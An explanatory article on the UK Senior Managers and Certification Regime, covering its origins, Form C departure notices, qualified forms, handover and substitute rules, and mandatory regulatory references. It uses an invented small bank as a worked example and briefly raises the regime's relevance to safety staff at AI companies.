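# Departure notices and regulatory references under the UK Senior Managers and Certification Regime, and their use for AI safety roles

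## The regime and the people it covers

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR) is the set of UK rules on the personal accountability of people who work in financial firms. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 provides the framework, and two regulators write and enforce the detailed rules. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates the conduct of financial firms. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks, insurers and some investment firms. These are usually called dual-regulated firms because the FCA regulates them too.

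Two duties under the regime concern people who leave. A firm must notify the regulator on Form C when a senior manager stops performing the role, and it must provide a regulatory reference covering conduct and fitness when another regulated firm considers hiring its former staff. Both the form and the reference give information about what the leaver did. This limits their use as a model for safety staff at the companies that train the most capable AI models, where a departure is mostly of interest for what the employer may be doing wrong.

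### The failures behind it

HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2025) traces the regime to the financial crisis of 2007–08 and the LIBOR scandal of 2012, in which bank staff and brokers had manipulated a benchmark interest rate. In July 2012 Parliament appointed ten of its members to the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, under the Conservative MP Andrew Tyrie. The commission's final report, *Changing banking for good* (2013), put the peak cash cost of the bank rescues at £133 billion and found that regulators had seldom taken action against anyone senior.

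The Commission put much of the blame on the system then in force, the Approved Persons Regime. Under it the regulator vetted people before they took up certain jobs, which gave, in the Commission's words, "a largely illusory impression of regulatory control over individuals". Nobody had defined what each of those people was responsible for. When a bank failed or mis-sold a product, its executives could say that they had not known, or that a committee had made the decision, and the regulator had no agreed division of duties with which to challenge them. The regime also left out many of those involved in the LIBOR manipulation, who had never needed approval and so were beyond the regulator's effective reach.

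The Commission wanted to replace the existing system with two new regimes. A Senior Persons Regime would assign every key activity and risk in a bank to a named individual who had formally accepted it. Boards and committees could still take decisions together, but one person would answer for the result. A Licensing Regime would cover a wider group whose behaviour could seriously harm the bank or its customers. Employers would check that these people were fit for the work, and the regulator would not approve them in advance. A single set of Banking Standards Rules would bind both groups. After a proven failure by a bank, its senior people would have to show that they had taken all reasonable steps to prevent it, and reckless management would become a crime.

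The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards was more tentative about staff who carried a bad record from one employer to the next. It recommended that banks report disciplinary action to the regulators, and that the regulators explore whether prospective employers could learn of disciplinary dismissals, though it conceded that the law might make this difficult. Only one of its proposals on departures had the leaver write about the state of the business. Under that proposal, each departing Senior Person would write a handover certificate setting out how they had exercised their responsibilities and which problems their successor should know about.

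Two years later, the Fair and Effective Markets Review (2015) covered the movement of staff between firms, a problem known as "rolling bad apples", more fully. The Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA ran the Review together after misconduct in the bond, currency and commodity markets. Firms told the Review that it was getting harder to learn anything useful from a candidate's previous employer. Employers feared that former staff would sue over an unflattering reference. Many exits ended in a settlement that limited what the firm would disclose, and some people resigned before an investigation into them had finished. This evidence was industry testimony, not a count of cases, though the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had raised the same concern in 2014.

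Many respondents also thought the new regime would make matters worse. The regulator had vetted candidates under the old system and could draw on what it had learned from supervising many firms. Under the new regime, a single employer would judge most candidates, knowing only what the candidate and earlier employers chose to tell it. The Fair and Effective Markets Review therefore recommended that the regulators prescribe a mandatory form for references between firms. It also recommended extending the regime beyond banks, partly because non-bank brokers had taken part in the LIBOR manipulation.

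### When each kind of firm came in

Parliament enacted most of the Commission's scheme in the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013, under new names. Senior Persons became senior managers, licensed staff became certified staff, and the Banking Standards Rules became the Conduct Rules.

The regime began on 7 March 2016. The PRA's *Strengthening individual accountability in banking* (2015) lists the first firms covered as banks, building societies, credit unions and the investment firms that the PRA supervises. Insurers joined on 10 December 2018, having previously had a lighter scheme of their own. Most firms regulated only by the FCA, including asset managers, brokers, financial advisers and consumer lenders, followed on 9 December 2019.

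Some secondary accounts give a later date for this last group, such as 2021 in the National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026). The confusion probably comes from a transition period, which gave firms that joined in December 2019 until 31 March 2021 to complete their first round of certificates and bring the rest of their staff under the Conduct Rules. Payments firms remain outside the regime (National Law Review, *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms*, 2026).

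### Senior managers: approval by role

The Act defines a senior management function by what the job involves, whatever its title. The holder must be responsible for managing one or more aspects of the firm's affairs, so far as they relate to a regulated activity, and those aspects must involve a possible risk of serious consequences for the firm or for business or other interests in the UK. "Managing" includes taking part in decisions. The regulators list the functions within this definition that need approval, such as chief executive, chief finance officer and chief risk officer.

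Each approval covers one person in a specific function at a specific firm. A chief risk officer who moves to another bank needs a new approval, and a finance chief who becomes chief executive of the same bank usually does too. Under the FCA's rules, the arrangement that puts someone in the role need not be a written contract, and someone employed by a parent company can need approval for their work at a subsidiary. According to HM Treasury, the FCA approved 5,264 applications and the PRA approved 1,130 in the financial year 2024–25.

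If a senior manager falls ill or leaves without warning, the firm may put in a substitute for up to 12 weeks without regulatory approval. Since April 2026, the substitute may stay longer if the firm applies for approval of a replacement within those 12 weeks. The firm must still satisfy itself that the substitute is fit for the role.

With each application, the firm sends a statement of responsibilities setting out which parts of the business the person will manage. This directly addresses the Commission's complaint that nobody could say who had been in charge of what. The firm must keep the statement up to date, though since April 2026 it has had up to six months to notify the regulator of changes.

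The statement gains its force from the Duty of Responsibility, a provision of the Act under which a regulator can penalise a senior manager for a failing by the firm. The regulator has to establish all of the following:

- the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
- at that time the senior manager was responsible for managing the activity in which the breach occurred;
- the senior manager did not take the steps that one could reasonably expect of someone in that position to avoid the breach or to stop it.

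The 2013 Act had gone further, with a "presumption of responsibility" that required senior managers at banks to prove they had taken reasonable steps, much as the Commission had wanted. Parliament dropped the presumption in 2016 and placed the burden of proof on the regulator. A law-firm note published on Mondaq in May 2026 reported that there had been no cases under the Duty, so the meaning of "reasonable steps" still depends largely on regulators' guidance. Senior managers at banks, building societies and the largest investment firms also face a separate criminal offence for a decision that causes the institution to fail. The offence requires that the manager knew of the risk and that their conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected.

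### Certified staff: the firm decides

The regime also covers less senior people whose jobs could cause significant harm to the firm or its customers, such as traders, investment advisers and managers of large lending portfolios. The regulators specify the kinds of job, but they do not approve the people in them. The firm must take reasonable care that nobody does such a job without a valid certificate, which the firm issues and which lasts a year. The certificate states that the firm is satisfied that the person is fit and proper, and describes the work it covers. A firm that refuses a certificate must tell the person its reasons and what it proposes to do next. According to HM Treasury, about 139,000 people held certificates in June 2025, covering about 262,000 functions. In October 2026 the regulators proposed abolishing this part of the regime, with final rules planned for the second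 half of 2027.

The fit and proper test is broadly the same for certified staff and senior managers. It covers honesty, integrity and reputation, competence and capability, and financial soundness. An old conviction or a bankruptcy counts against a candidate without automatically ruling them out, so the assessor has to use judgement, and two firms can reach different views of the same history. The firm assesses a senior manager first, and the regulator then makes its own assessment. After the appointment, the firm must consider at least once a year whether there are grounds on which the regulator could withdraw its approval. Only the firm assesses certified staff, so its decision depends heavily on what earlier employers tell it.

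### The Conduct Rules

The third part of the regime sets standards of behaviour and involves no approval or certificate. The FCA applies it to almost everyone in a regulated firm, leaving out only staff in purely ancillary jobs, such as cleaners, caterers and receptionists. The PRA's version covers a narrower group. Under the FCA's rules, everyone in scope must:

1. act with integrity;
2. act with due skill, care and diligence;
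3. be open and cooperative with the regulators;
4. pay due regard to customers' interests and treat them fairly;
5. observe proper standards of market conduct;
6. act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, a rule that the FCA added in July 2023.

Senior managers have four further duties. They must take reasonable steps to control their part of the business effectively, to ensure that it complies with regulation, and to delegate only to suitable people and oversee them. They must also disclose any information that the regulators would reasonably expect to be told. This last duty is personal, so a senior manager must make sure that the regulator learns of any such matter within their own responsibilities, even if the firm would prefer to wait.

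A regulator can fine someone who breaks a Conduct Rule or ban them from the industry, and the firm must report certain breaches and the resulting discipline. Until recently the rules were narrower outside banking. At a bank they covered conduct in any of the bank's activities, which could include how a manager treated a colleague. At other firms they covered only conduct linked to the financial business, so a manager who assaulted a junior could argue that they did not apply. Since 1 September 2026 the FCA has also applied them to serious bullying, harassment and violence between colleagues at non-banks. The Conduct Rules do not cover behaviour in private life, though a firm may consider it when judging whether someone is fit and proper.

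### One small bank

An invented bank with ninety staff, two branches and a book of mortgages shows how the parts fit together.

| Post | Part of the regime | Who decides fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive, chief finance officer, chief risk officer, chair of the board | Senior manager | The bank, then the PRA with the FCA's consent |
| Head of compliance, money-laundering reporting officer | Senior manager | The bank, then the FCA |
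| Mortgage adviser, treasury dealer | Certified staff | The bank alone, every year |
| Cashier, loan-processing clerk | Conduct Rules only | No certificate or approval; the bank makes its ordinary hiring checks |
| Cleaner, receptionist, security guard | None | No assessment under the regime |

If one of the mortgage advisers enters false incomes on loan applications to get them approved, she breaks the first Conduct Rule. The bank can discipline her and refuse to renew her certificate, and the regulators can fine or ban her.

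If the applications went through because nobody checked them, the bank may have broken the FCA's rules, and the regulators will use the statements of responsibilities to identify who managed the controls on lending, in this case the chief risk officer. He did not falsify anything and may never have met the adviser. The case against him would depend on whether he had, for example, arranged for someone to sample the files, or had acted when internal audit warned him that nobody was doing so. Resigning would not protect him, because the regulators can still take action against a former senior manager for misconduct while in post.

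## Telling the regulator that a senior manager has left

SUP 10C, the chapter on senior managers in the FCA's supervision manual, requires a firm to file Form C no later than ten business days after a senior manager permanently stops performing a function.

The PRA has a matching rule, with the same deadline, for the functions it approves, and the two regulators share one form. At a bank, the head of compliance comes under the FCA's rule and the chief risk officer under the PRA's. Some documents give a deadline of seven business days. That was still the PRA's limit in 2024 for insurers outside the Solvency II capital regime. The FCA's *Approved persons help text*, a guide to the online forms, also gives seven days, but that figure is out of date.

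### When a function ends for good

A manager has "permanently" ceased a function once they no longer have approval to perform it, even if they plan to return to it. The firm would need a fresh approval before they could do so. The FCA's examples are resignation, dismissal, retirement, death, a move to another firm and a move to a different job in the same firm. A finance chief who becomes chief executive of the same bank has therefore ceased a function without leaving. The bank would use Form E, which combines the notice with the application for her new role.

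The approval ends automatically with the arrangement under which the manager performed the function, even if the firm has filed nothing. The firm's ten days to notify the regulator start when the manager stops performing the function, which can be long before they leave the payroll. If someone resigns on six months' notice, gives up the function at once and stays on as a consultant to help with the handover, the firm's deadline falls near the start of those six months.

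Sick leave or parental leave does not count as leaving if the firm is keeping the role open. The manager's approval continues, and the firm does not file Form C. If the absence lasts more than 12 weeks, the firm reports it on Form D within seven business days of the end of the twelfth week. It also reports the manager's return within seven business days. If the firm got approval for a stand-in during a long absence, it files Form C for the stand-in when the original manager comes back.

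A firm may also file the notice early. If the leaving date then changes, the firm should give the FCA the new date. If the manager decides to stay, the firm should explain why the notice was unnecessary.

### What the firm puts on Form C

The FCA and PRA's *Form C* (2020) has five sections. In October 2023, the regulators consulted on a version with the same questions and an added box for the sixth Conduct Rule. The page for the FCA's *SUP 10C Annex 5R Form C* lists the latest update as December 2023.

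| Section | What the firm enters |
|---|---|
| 1 | The leaver's name, date of birth, National Insurance number, contact details and regulatory reference number |
| 2 | The firm's name and reference number, and a contact for questions |
| 3 | Each function that the person is giving up, the date, the reason, and any misconduct that the firm is reporting |
| 4 | Explanations and any other relevant information |
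| 5 | A declaration, signed for the firm |

The main part of the form is section 3, where the firm chooses a reason for the departure from two columns. Column A lists the ordinary reasons: internal move, resignation, redundancy, retirement and end of contract. Column B lists dismissal, suspension and "other", and a firm that ticks any of these must give a full explanation in section 4.

The form has no question about why a person resigned. The firm would tick the same box for a chief risk officer who left because the board kept overruling him as for one who left for a better-paid job. The FCA's help text does require the firm to explain fully if it asked the manager to resign or has any doubts about their fitness. But both conditions concern the manager, so neither would reveal a manager's complaint about the firm.

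Section 3 also has space for two reports that the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 requires. One covers disciplinary action for breaking a Conduct Rule, and the other covers grounds on which the regulator could withdraw the person's approval. To report a breach, the firm ticks the rule concerned, describes what happened, and states what discipline it imposed and why.

Under the declaration in section 5, the firm must include information if there is any doubt about its relevance, and it may not assume that the regulators already know something because the press has covered it. Knowingly or recklessly giving false or misleading information can be a criminal offence. The FCA's help text also requires everything in the notice to be factual and provable. A firm with a strong suspicion but little evidence has to word its explanation to meet both the disclosure and proof requirements, for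 instance by reporting that an investigation is open without saying that the allegation is true.

### The qualified Form C and the early warning

Some departures need faster notice. The FCA's manual calls a Form C "qualified" if the information in it does any of the following:

- relates to the firm's having dismissed or suspended the manager;
- relates to the manager's having resigned while the firm, the FCA or another regulatory body was investigating them;
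- otherwise "reasonably suggests that it may affect" the FCA's assessment of the manager's fitness and propriety;
- includes a statutory notice of disciplinary action or of grounds for withdrawing approval.

A firm must file a qualified form when it dismisses a senior manager for any reason. A bank that dismisses its chief risk officer after a quarrel over strategy must file one, just as it would after a fraud. A firm must also file one when a senior manager resigns while under investigation, even if the investigation has found nothing so far. Deciding whether information "may affect" the regulator's assessment takes more judgement, but the threshold is low, so a departure that looks routine can still require a qualified form. For example, a bank must file one if it discovers that its retiring finance chief hid a personal bankruptcy.

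The form's layout could mislead a firm. Its instructions tie the early warning to the reasons in column B, but resignation is in column A. If a manager resigns during an investigation, the firm therefore ticks column A even though the form is qualified. The rule takes precedence over the form's layout, so the firm has to go by the list above rather than the column.

A firm that ticks "suspension" on Form C gives up the manager's approval and, according to the help text, has to apply again on Form A if it wants them back. If it expects the manager to return, it has good reason to report the suspension on Form D instead, which leaves the approval in place.

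The firm must warn the regulator as soon as practicable after it knows, or has information reasonably suggesting, that it will file a qualified form. Under FCA guidance, this means within one business day where possible. The firm can email or telephone, but if it telephones, it should speak directly to its usual supervisor, and a voicemail is unlikely to be enough. The duty can arise before anyone has left, such as when a disciplinary process is clearly heading for dismissal. If the firm then files no Form C, for example because the manager kept their job after the hearing, it should tell the regulator why.

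The firm must inform the FCA despite any agreement on the terms of departure, including one reached through Acas, the state conciliation service for employment disputes. It should not sign terms that could conflict with this duty. A settlement can limit what the firm announces to staff or the press, but the firm should still give the regulator the facts.

### What the leaver and the public can see

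Only the firm signs Form C. This deliberately differs from Form A, the application for approval, which both the firm and the candidate sign. The FCA's rules on the notice do not require the firm to show the leaver the form, give them a copy or let them comment before submitting it.

The form has one place for the leaver's own account to the regulator, a question in Section 4 about any other information that "the approved person or the firm" considers relevant. But the firm fills in the form, and it doesn't have to ask the leaver for an account. The consultation draft, the FCA and PRA's *Form C* (2023), opens with a statement that the regulators will treat both the firm and the approved person as having considered the guidance notes. That makes sense only if the approved person has seen the form, but the draft has no place for their signature.

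A leaver who disagrees with the firm can write to the regulator independently. The declaration on Form C is a reminder that approved persons, as well as firms, have a duty of disclosure. If a manager has already raised a concern with the regulator, their account may be on file before the firm's version arrives. A manager who kept quiet until leaving has to rely on the firm to be fair or contact the regulator themselves.

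The public learns much less. The Financial Services Register, which anyone can search online, shows which functions a person holds or has held, with dates, and any disciplinary action the regulators have published. A reader can see that a chief risk officer's approval ended on 30 June, but not whether he retired or the bank dismissed him. Only the regulators receive the explanation in section 4, so a future employer has to rely on the regulatory reference.

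The Act generally prevents the regulators from passing on confidential information unless the person who supplied it and the person it concerns both consent, with exceptions such as disclosure that helps a regulator do its work. In an older version of the notice, *Form C* (2013), the FCA and PRA promised to use the personal information only for their statutory functions unless "the applicant" gave permission. The applicant was the firm, so the leaver did not control even this safeguard. By 2020 the regulators had replaced the promise with links to their privacy notices.

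### Reports on people who stay

Form C is one of several notices about individuals, all of which the firm writes, and a regulator may already have received others by the time Form C arrives.

| Notice | Trigger | Deadline | Author | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form C | A senior manager permanently stops performing a function | Ten business days | Firm | The regulator that approved the function |
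| Early warning | The firm expects to file a qualified Form C | As soon as practicable, ideally one business day | Firm | The same regulator |
| Form D, on fitness | Information material to the fitness of a senior manager or a candidate | As soon as practicable, at most seven business days | Firm | The same regulator |
| Form D, on absence | A senior manager is away for more than 12 weeks, or returns | Seven business days in each case | Firm | The same regulator |
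| Conduct breach report, senior manager | The firm disciplines the manager for breaking a Conduct Rule | Seven business days on Form D, or with Form C if the manager is leaving | Firm | The same regulator |
| Conduct breach report, other staff | The firm disciplines the person for breaking a Conduct Rule | Once a year | Firm | The FCA |
| Yearly fitness review | The firm finds grounds on which the regulator could withdraw approval | Review at least once a year, then seven business days to report | Firm | The same regulator |
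| Directory update | A certified or assessed person leaves | Seven working days | Firm | Anyone who searches the Register |

Form D is the general notice for a senior manager who remains in post. A firm uses it for small matters, such as a change of name, and for serious ones, such as a criminal charge or a finding by another regulator. The test is whether the information would reasonably be material to assessing the manager's fitness. The firm need not reach a conclusion about the manager first, and if the matter is urgent, it should telephone its supervisor before completing the form. If the manager is already leaving, Form C and the early warning replace Form D, so the regulator does not receive the same facts twice.

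Section 64C of the Act requires a conduct breach report only when the firm has taken disciplinary action and a breach of the Conduct Rules was among the reasons. Disciplinary action means a formal written warning, suspension, dismissal, or a cut in pay or recovery of pay already awarded. The details are in SUP 15.11, another part of the FCA's manual. Parliament had originally planned to make firms report every known or suspected breach, but the Treasury removed that requirement shortly before the regime began, as the FCA's *Consequential Changes to the Senior Managers Regime* (2016) records.

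A breach report therefore depends on the employer's willingness to discipline. A firm that only speaks to someone informally, or lets them resign before the hearing, has taken no disciplinary action and has nothing to report under section 64C. For senior managers, the qualified Form C largely fills this gap, because resigning while under investigation is enough to require one. Certified staff have no Form C, so if a trader resigns a day before her hearing, the regulator won't learn why from either notice.

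According to the Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026), firms report breaches by staff below senior manager level in one annual return, and the regulators have proposed a higher reporting threshold for most of these staff.

Section 63(2A) of the Act requires firms to review their senior managers every year, but the review leads to a report to the regulator only if the firm thinks there are grounds for withdrawing an approval. A manager on sick or parental leave need not take part if that would be inappropriate, though the firm should consider updating the review when they return. The review should rarely produce anything new, because the firm must already report material information within seven business days. Its main use is to make somebody look at the whole record at once, because several minor incidents may together raise a doubt that none raised alone.

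### The empty post

When a senior manager leaves, banks, most insurers and the largest of the firms regulated only by the FCA also have a formal handover duty under a separate part of the FCA's manual, SYSC 25.9. The firm must take all reasonable steps to give the incoming manager the information and material that they could reasonably expect to need on starting. This includes possible or unresolved breaches of regulatory requirements and any unresolved concerns from a regulator. The firm must also have a handover policy and keep records of what it did.

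Providing handover material is the firm's duty, though the firm should normally get the predecessor to contribute. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards had proposed a handover certificate that would have been the leaver's duty instead. The handover material is more likely than any other departure document to contain a frank account of problems in the business. The firm must give it to the successor but does not have to send it to the regulator, though a supervisor can ask for it.

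If no successor is ready, the firm may be able to use the 12-week rule, which allows a substitute to do the job without approval. The absence has to be temporary or reasonably unforeseen, and the FCA interprets "unforeseen" strictly in its examples. A firm that agreed a retirement date with the manager a year ahead cannot use the rule, even if the manager gives formal notice only shortly before leaving. The rule also doesn't apply when a fixed-term contract runs out, or when a manager resigns on long notice and then falls ill just before the notice expires, because the firm had long known that the post would fall vacant. It does apply when a manager suddenly falls ill and then resigns.

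The 12-week limit applies to all substitutes combined, so if one covers for ten weeks, the next has two. The extension introduced in April 2026 applies only if the firm submits a valid and complete application within the 12 weeks. It lasts until the FCA has finally decided that application, including any appeal to the Tribunal. In one of the FCA's examples, the firm applies after five weeks, withdraws the application after seven, applies for a different candidate after nine, and receives approval after 17. The rule allows the substitute to serve for all 17 weeks, but the extension would not have been available if the second application had come after the twelfth week.

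Some firms asked for six months, arguing that 12 weeks is often too short to recruit a permanent successor. The FCA replied in *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026), the policy statement that made the changes, that a firm that needs longer can apply for approval of an interim manager instead. An October 2026 proposal, described in Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026), would lengthen the period to 18 weeks.

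The substitute must already be subject to the Conduct Rules and, since April 2026, must also follow the senior managers' rules. If the substitute breaks one of those rules, the firm must tell the FCA as soon as practicable rather than wait for the annual return. The firm may not give the substitute certain responsibilities that the FCA requires it to assign to a senior manager, unless the substitute is already one of its senior managers. Another senior manager takes on those responsibilities in the meantime.

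A firm does not routinely have to report that it is using the rule. It uses Form C to tell the regulator that a chief risk officer has gone, but the form has no question about who is doing the job now. The firm should volunteer this if the FCA might reasonably doubt the substitute's suitability, but the firm, which chose the substitute, also decides whether the FCA might have such doubts.

For certified staff, the only routine notice of departure is an update to the Directory, a list of certified and certain other staff that the FCA publishes through the Register. The update records that the person has left, but not why. The April 2026 changes gave firms 20 business days for most updates but kept seven working days for leavers. Most respondents to the consultation agreed with the shorter limit because of the risk of fraud and harm to consumers. A former adviser who still appears under a bank's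 name can use the entry to win customers' trust. A few respondents preferred a single deadline for all updates.

### What the regulator can do with a notice

When a firm submits an ordinary Form C, the regulator usually just closes its record for that function, though supervisors may ask how the firm is covering the work. A qualified form gives supervisors more to investigate. By signing, the firm authorises the regulators to verify the contents and make further enquiries, and the FCA reserves the right in its help text to use the information in any of its regulatory functions. The regulator can open its own investigation into the leaver or the firm. It can also keep the form until the person next applies for approval, when any unexplained discrepancy between the candidate's account and the former employer's is likely to delay the application or cause it to fail. The retained form matters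 particularly when someone changes jobs quickly, because a candidate who held an approval within the previous six months can often use a shortened application form, on the basis that the FCA already has most of the information it needs.

When a firm submits Form D or a report from its yearly review, the person usually still holds an approval, which the regulator can withdraw or attach conditions to. A conduct breach report may lead to a fine or a ban, but the regulator has to establish the breach itself and can disagree with the firm about whether one occurred.

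The manager gains formal rights only when the regulator proposes to withdraw an approval, impose a fine, issue a ban or refuse a later application. The regulator must then send them a warning notice and consider their response before deciding, and they can take the decision to the Upper Tribunal. If the regulator files the Form C without acting on it and the manager never applies for another senior post, they may never learn what their employer wrote.

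### One chief risk officer, three departures

The invented bank from the previous section had a chief risk officer whose department never checked the mortgage applications on which an adviser had entered false incomes. Suppose first that nobody has found this out when he agrees in January to retire on Tuesday 30 June. The bank has months to prepare the handover, find a successor and obtain the PRA's approval, and because it foresaw the vacancy it should not count on the 12-week rule. It can send Form C in advance and must send it by 14 July, ticking retirement as the reason and adding no explanation. If internal audit discovers the unchecked files in May, however, the bank has information that may affect the PRA's view of his fitness. It should warn the PRA at once, and its Form C is then qualified, although the reason on it is still retirement.

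In the second version, audit reports the problem in March. The bank opens an investigation into the chief risk officer and informs the PRA within seven business days, because he is still in post. On Monday 8 June he resigns and stops work the same day. The bank should warn the PRA by Tuesday that a qualified form is coming, and must file it by 22 June. On the form, it ticks resignation and explains the investigation in section 4. It does not file a conduct breach report, because it has not disciplined him. His deputy can fill the post under the 12-week rule, because the bank had no reason to expect the vacancy. If the investigation continues and clears him in August, the bank should tell the PRA, because it undertook in the declaration to report any material change in the information it gave.

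In the third case, the investigation finishes while he is still employed. The bank concludes that he ignored two warnings from audit and dismisses him on 8 June. The bank had to give its early warning sooner this time, once dismissal became likely. On Form C, it ticks dismissal, marks the senior managers' rule on effective control of the business as breached, and describes the breach and the discipline. The form serves as both the departure notice and the conduct breach report. The PRA can investigate him for the breach and ask why the chief executive let two audit warnings go unanswered.

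If the bank instead dismisses him because he and the chief executive could no longer work together, it leaves the conduct boxes blank and makes no breach report, but the form is still qualified and the bank still has to explain the dismissal in section 4. He may believe that the quarrel began when he tried to have the loan files checked. The bank does not have to include his view, so unless he contacts the PRA or its supervisors contact him, they will have only the bank's explanation.

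## The conduct reference between employers

A new employer learns about a candidate's record mainly from the regulatory reference, which earlier employers must write in a set format, and does not see Form C. The rules are in the FCA handbook chapter *SYSC 22 Regulatory references*, last amended on 24 April 2026. The PRA has parallel rules for dual-regulated firms, and a firm can satisfy both regulators with one document. Unlike Form C, the reference also covers certified staff, although in October 2026 the regulators proposed to end that coverage.

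The Fair and Effective Markets Review recommended the set form in 2015. The two regulators received 30 responses to their consultation, according to the FCA's *Strengthening accountability in banking and insurance* (2016), the policy statement that announced the final rules. Most respondents supported the idea, but some firms thought they might need a year to build the systems. The regulators therefore ran an interim version from March 2016 and brought the full rules into force on 7 March 2017, at first only for banks and insurers.

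### Who needs a reference, and from whom

A firm must seek references before it appoints someone to a senior management function or certifies an employee. Most firms regulated only by the FCA must also seek them for board directors who are not senior managers. Until April 2026, this requirement covered only those directors whose fitness the firm already had to assess under another rule. At banks, the PRA (2026) requires references for non-executive directors who do not need its approval. The rules also cover contractors and volunteers, so a credit union needs references for an unpaid helper in a certified job. The invented bank needs no references for a cashier or loan-processing clerk, because only the Conduct Rules apply to those posts.

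The hiring firm must take reasonable steps to get references from the candidate's current employer and every other employer from the past six years. If the firm had to ask only the latest employer, a trader could hide a bad record by working somewhere else for a year.

The hiring firm's duty to request references also covers employers outside finance. In response to the 2015 consultation, some firms wanted to approach only banks and insurers, arguing that other employers would not know what bears on fitness for a financial job. The FCA refused because this would have reduced the exchange of information and weakened the hiring firm's checks. It accepted that a shop or a law firm would probably send an ordinary employment reference, but thought that even this could contain important information.

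The PRA goes somewhat further than the FCA by also requiring its firms to approach any regulated firm where the candidate held a relevant function without being an employee. They should also approach other organisations where the candidate had a role, such as a non-executive directorship. The FCA's definition of "employer" is wider than the everyday meaning, so a hiring firm may need the candidate's help to draw up the list of employers to contact. If the candidate was a sole trader, the firm does not need to ask them for a reference for that work.

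Neither regulator defines "reasonable steps". The FCA left this to each firm in 2016 because the answer depends on the case.

### When the hiring firm must ask

The firm should have the references before it issues an employee's certificate or appoints a board director. If a certified job falls vacant without warning, the firm may issue the certificate first. It must then get the references as soon as it reasonably can and reconsider the certificate if they raise concerns.

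A firm also formally needs a reference to renew a certificate. In practice it can nearly always rely on the one it already has, unless the person's role has changed substantially. When someone moves to a different job that needs a reference, the firm should consider asking the former employer to reissue or amend the old one.

The timing is harder for senior managers, because they often apply for the new post before telling their current employer. The firm must take reasonable steps to get the references at least one month before the regulator's time for deciding the application runs out. The regulators currently have three months, so the references are due by the end of the second month. The FCA normally expects the firm to have them before it applies for approval, because the Act already requires the firm to satisfy itself that the candidate is fit. The FCA accepts a delay if an earlier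 request would seriously risk exposing a confidential deal, forcing a premature public announcement or deterring the candidate from applying.

If the current employer is a listed company, it may have to tell the market when it learns that its finance chief plans to leave. In that case, the hiring firm can wait until the end of the application period to get that employer's reference. The PRA requires a firm that applies without all the references to explain why, list the evidence that satisfied it of the candidate's fitness, and commit to getting the rest. The PRA will start work on the application but won't approve the candidate until the firm confirms that it has the references it needs. The FCA can formally request the missing information and pause the time limit for its decision while it waits.

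### The request and the four-week reply

The hiring firm must say why it wants the reference and should make clear that the regulatory rules apply, for instance by attaching the template. The former employer must then supply everything the rules require, even if the request does not list it. A headhunter may collect the reference for the hiring firm, as long as the former employer knows which firm the headhunter is acting for.

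The rule requires the former employer to reply "as soon as reasonably practicable". In 2016 the FCA added guidance that six weeks should normally be enough, and since 24 April 2026 the period has been four weeks. Firms had complained that slow references held up recruitment, and the FCA chose the new period after talking to people who recruit for the industry. Some respondents wanted the FCA to make the limit a rule so that everyone would comply, but it kept the limit as guidance to leave room for complicated cases.

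In its *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026), the PRA set no deadline of its own, partly because one would put pressure on the people preparing references. It said the FCA's four weeks would be "binding for all firms", which overstates the FCA's text. A firm that takes six weeks over a difficult case has not broken a fixed deadline, though it might have to show that it could not reasonably have replied sooner.

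Another change in April 2026 helps firms that are not yet authorised. A new bank has to find its senior people before it gets its licence, but previously firms had to answer reference requests only from authorised firms. Now an existing firm must also answer requests from an applicant for authorisation, on the same terms, if the applicant will come under the SMCR once authorised. The former employer can stop sending updates if the applicant withdraws its application or the regulator rejects it.

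### What the template covers

The former employer must use the FCA's template, though it may make small changes to the layout. The template has seven questions after the names and dates. The employer must answer all of them, ticking "no" where it has nothing to disclose.

| Question | What the former employer discloses |
|---|---|
| A | Whether the person was a certified employee or held an approved function |
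| B | Whether the person held certain other posts, such as board director or head of a key function at an insurer |
| C | The details and dates of each post under A or B, with any condition, suspension or time limit on an approval |
| D | Any other job at the firm, usually by title, department and business unit |
| E | Whether the firm concluded that the person was not fit and proper |
| F | Disciplinary action for a breach of the conduct standards or for lack of fitness |
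| G | Any other information that the firm reasonably considers relevant to the person's fitness |

Questions A to F are fixed disclosures, which the firm must answer whether or not it thinks the new employer needs the answers. The first four produce a plain employment history. The 2015 draft would also have required a summary of the person's responsibilities in each job, but the FCA dropped this requirement after firms called it disproportionate.

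Question E covers only conclusions that the firm reached in a formal assessment, either when reviewing an approved person's fitness or when deciding whether to issue or renew a certificate. A head of trading's private opinion that one of his dealers is dishonest does not count. If the firm disciplined the person because of its finding, it gives the details under question F. Otherwise, it sets out the facts under E.

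For question F, disciplinary action has the same meaning as in a conduct breach report. A suspension while the firm investigates does not count, nor does a smaller bonus after a bad year. The firm describes the breach, when it happened, why the firm took action and what the outcome was. The regulators first proposed that references list every breach of the conduct standards. The FCA narrowed this to breaches that led to disciplinary action, to match the Treasury's change to firms' reports to the regulator.

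A reference can contain discipline that the regulator never heard about. A firm makes a conduct breach report only if a breach of the Conduct Rules was among its reasons for the discipline. For a reference, the FCA expects the firm to consider whether the facts amounted to a breach, even if nobody had considered this before. Suppose a bank gave a dealer a written warning under its staff handbook for falsifying a note of a client call. The bank may have reported nothing at the time, but when a new employer asks for a reference, the bank should recognise a failure of integrity and put the warning under question F. Some older discipline is exempt if the firm's records do not show whether there was a breach.

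Question G is the open one, and it requires the most judgement. The firm must disclose whatever else it knows and reasonably considers relevant to the new employer's assessment. The FCA lists some matters to take into account:

- the main criteria of the fit and proper test;
- relevant customer complaints against the person that the firm has upheld or not yet resolved;
- money that the person still owes from commission payments;
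- for some sellers of life insurance, how long customers kept their policies.

Since April 2026 the chapter has also explained how to handle a breach that did not lead to formal discipline. Suppose a mortgage adviser sent a customer the wrong documents, and her manager talked to her about it but took no further action. The bank should not report this under F. It should report it under G if it would be reasonable to consider the breach relevant to her fitness, and otherwise it can leave it out. One careless mistake probably would not qualify, but a string of them might. The hiring firm cannot tell from a "no" under G whether there was no breach or the former employer thought it too minor to mention.

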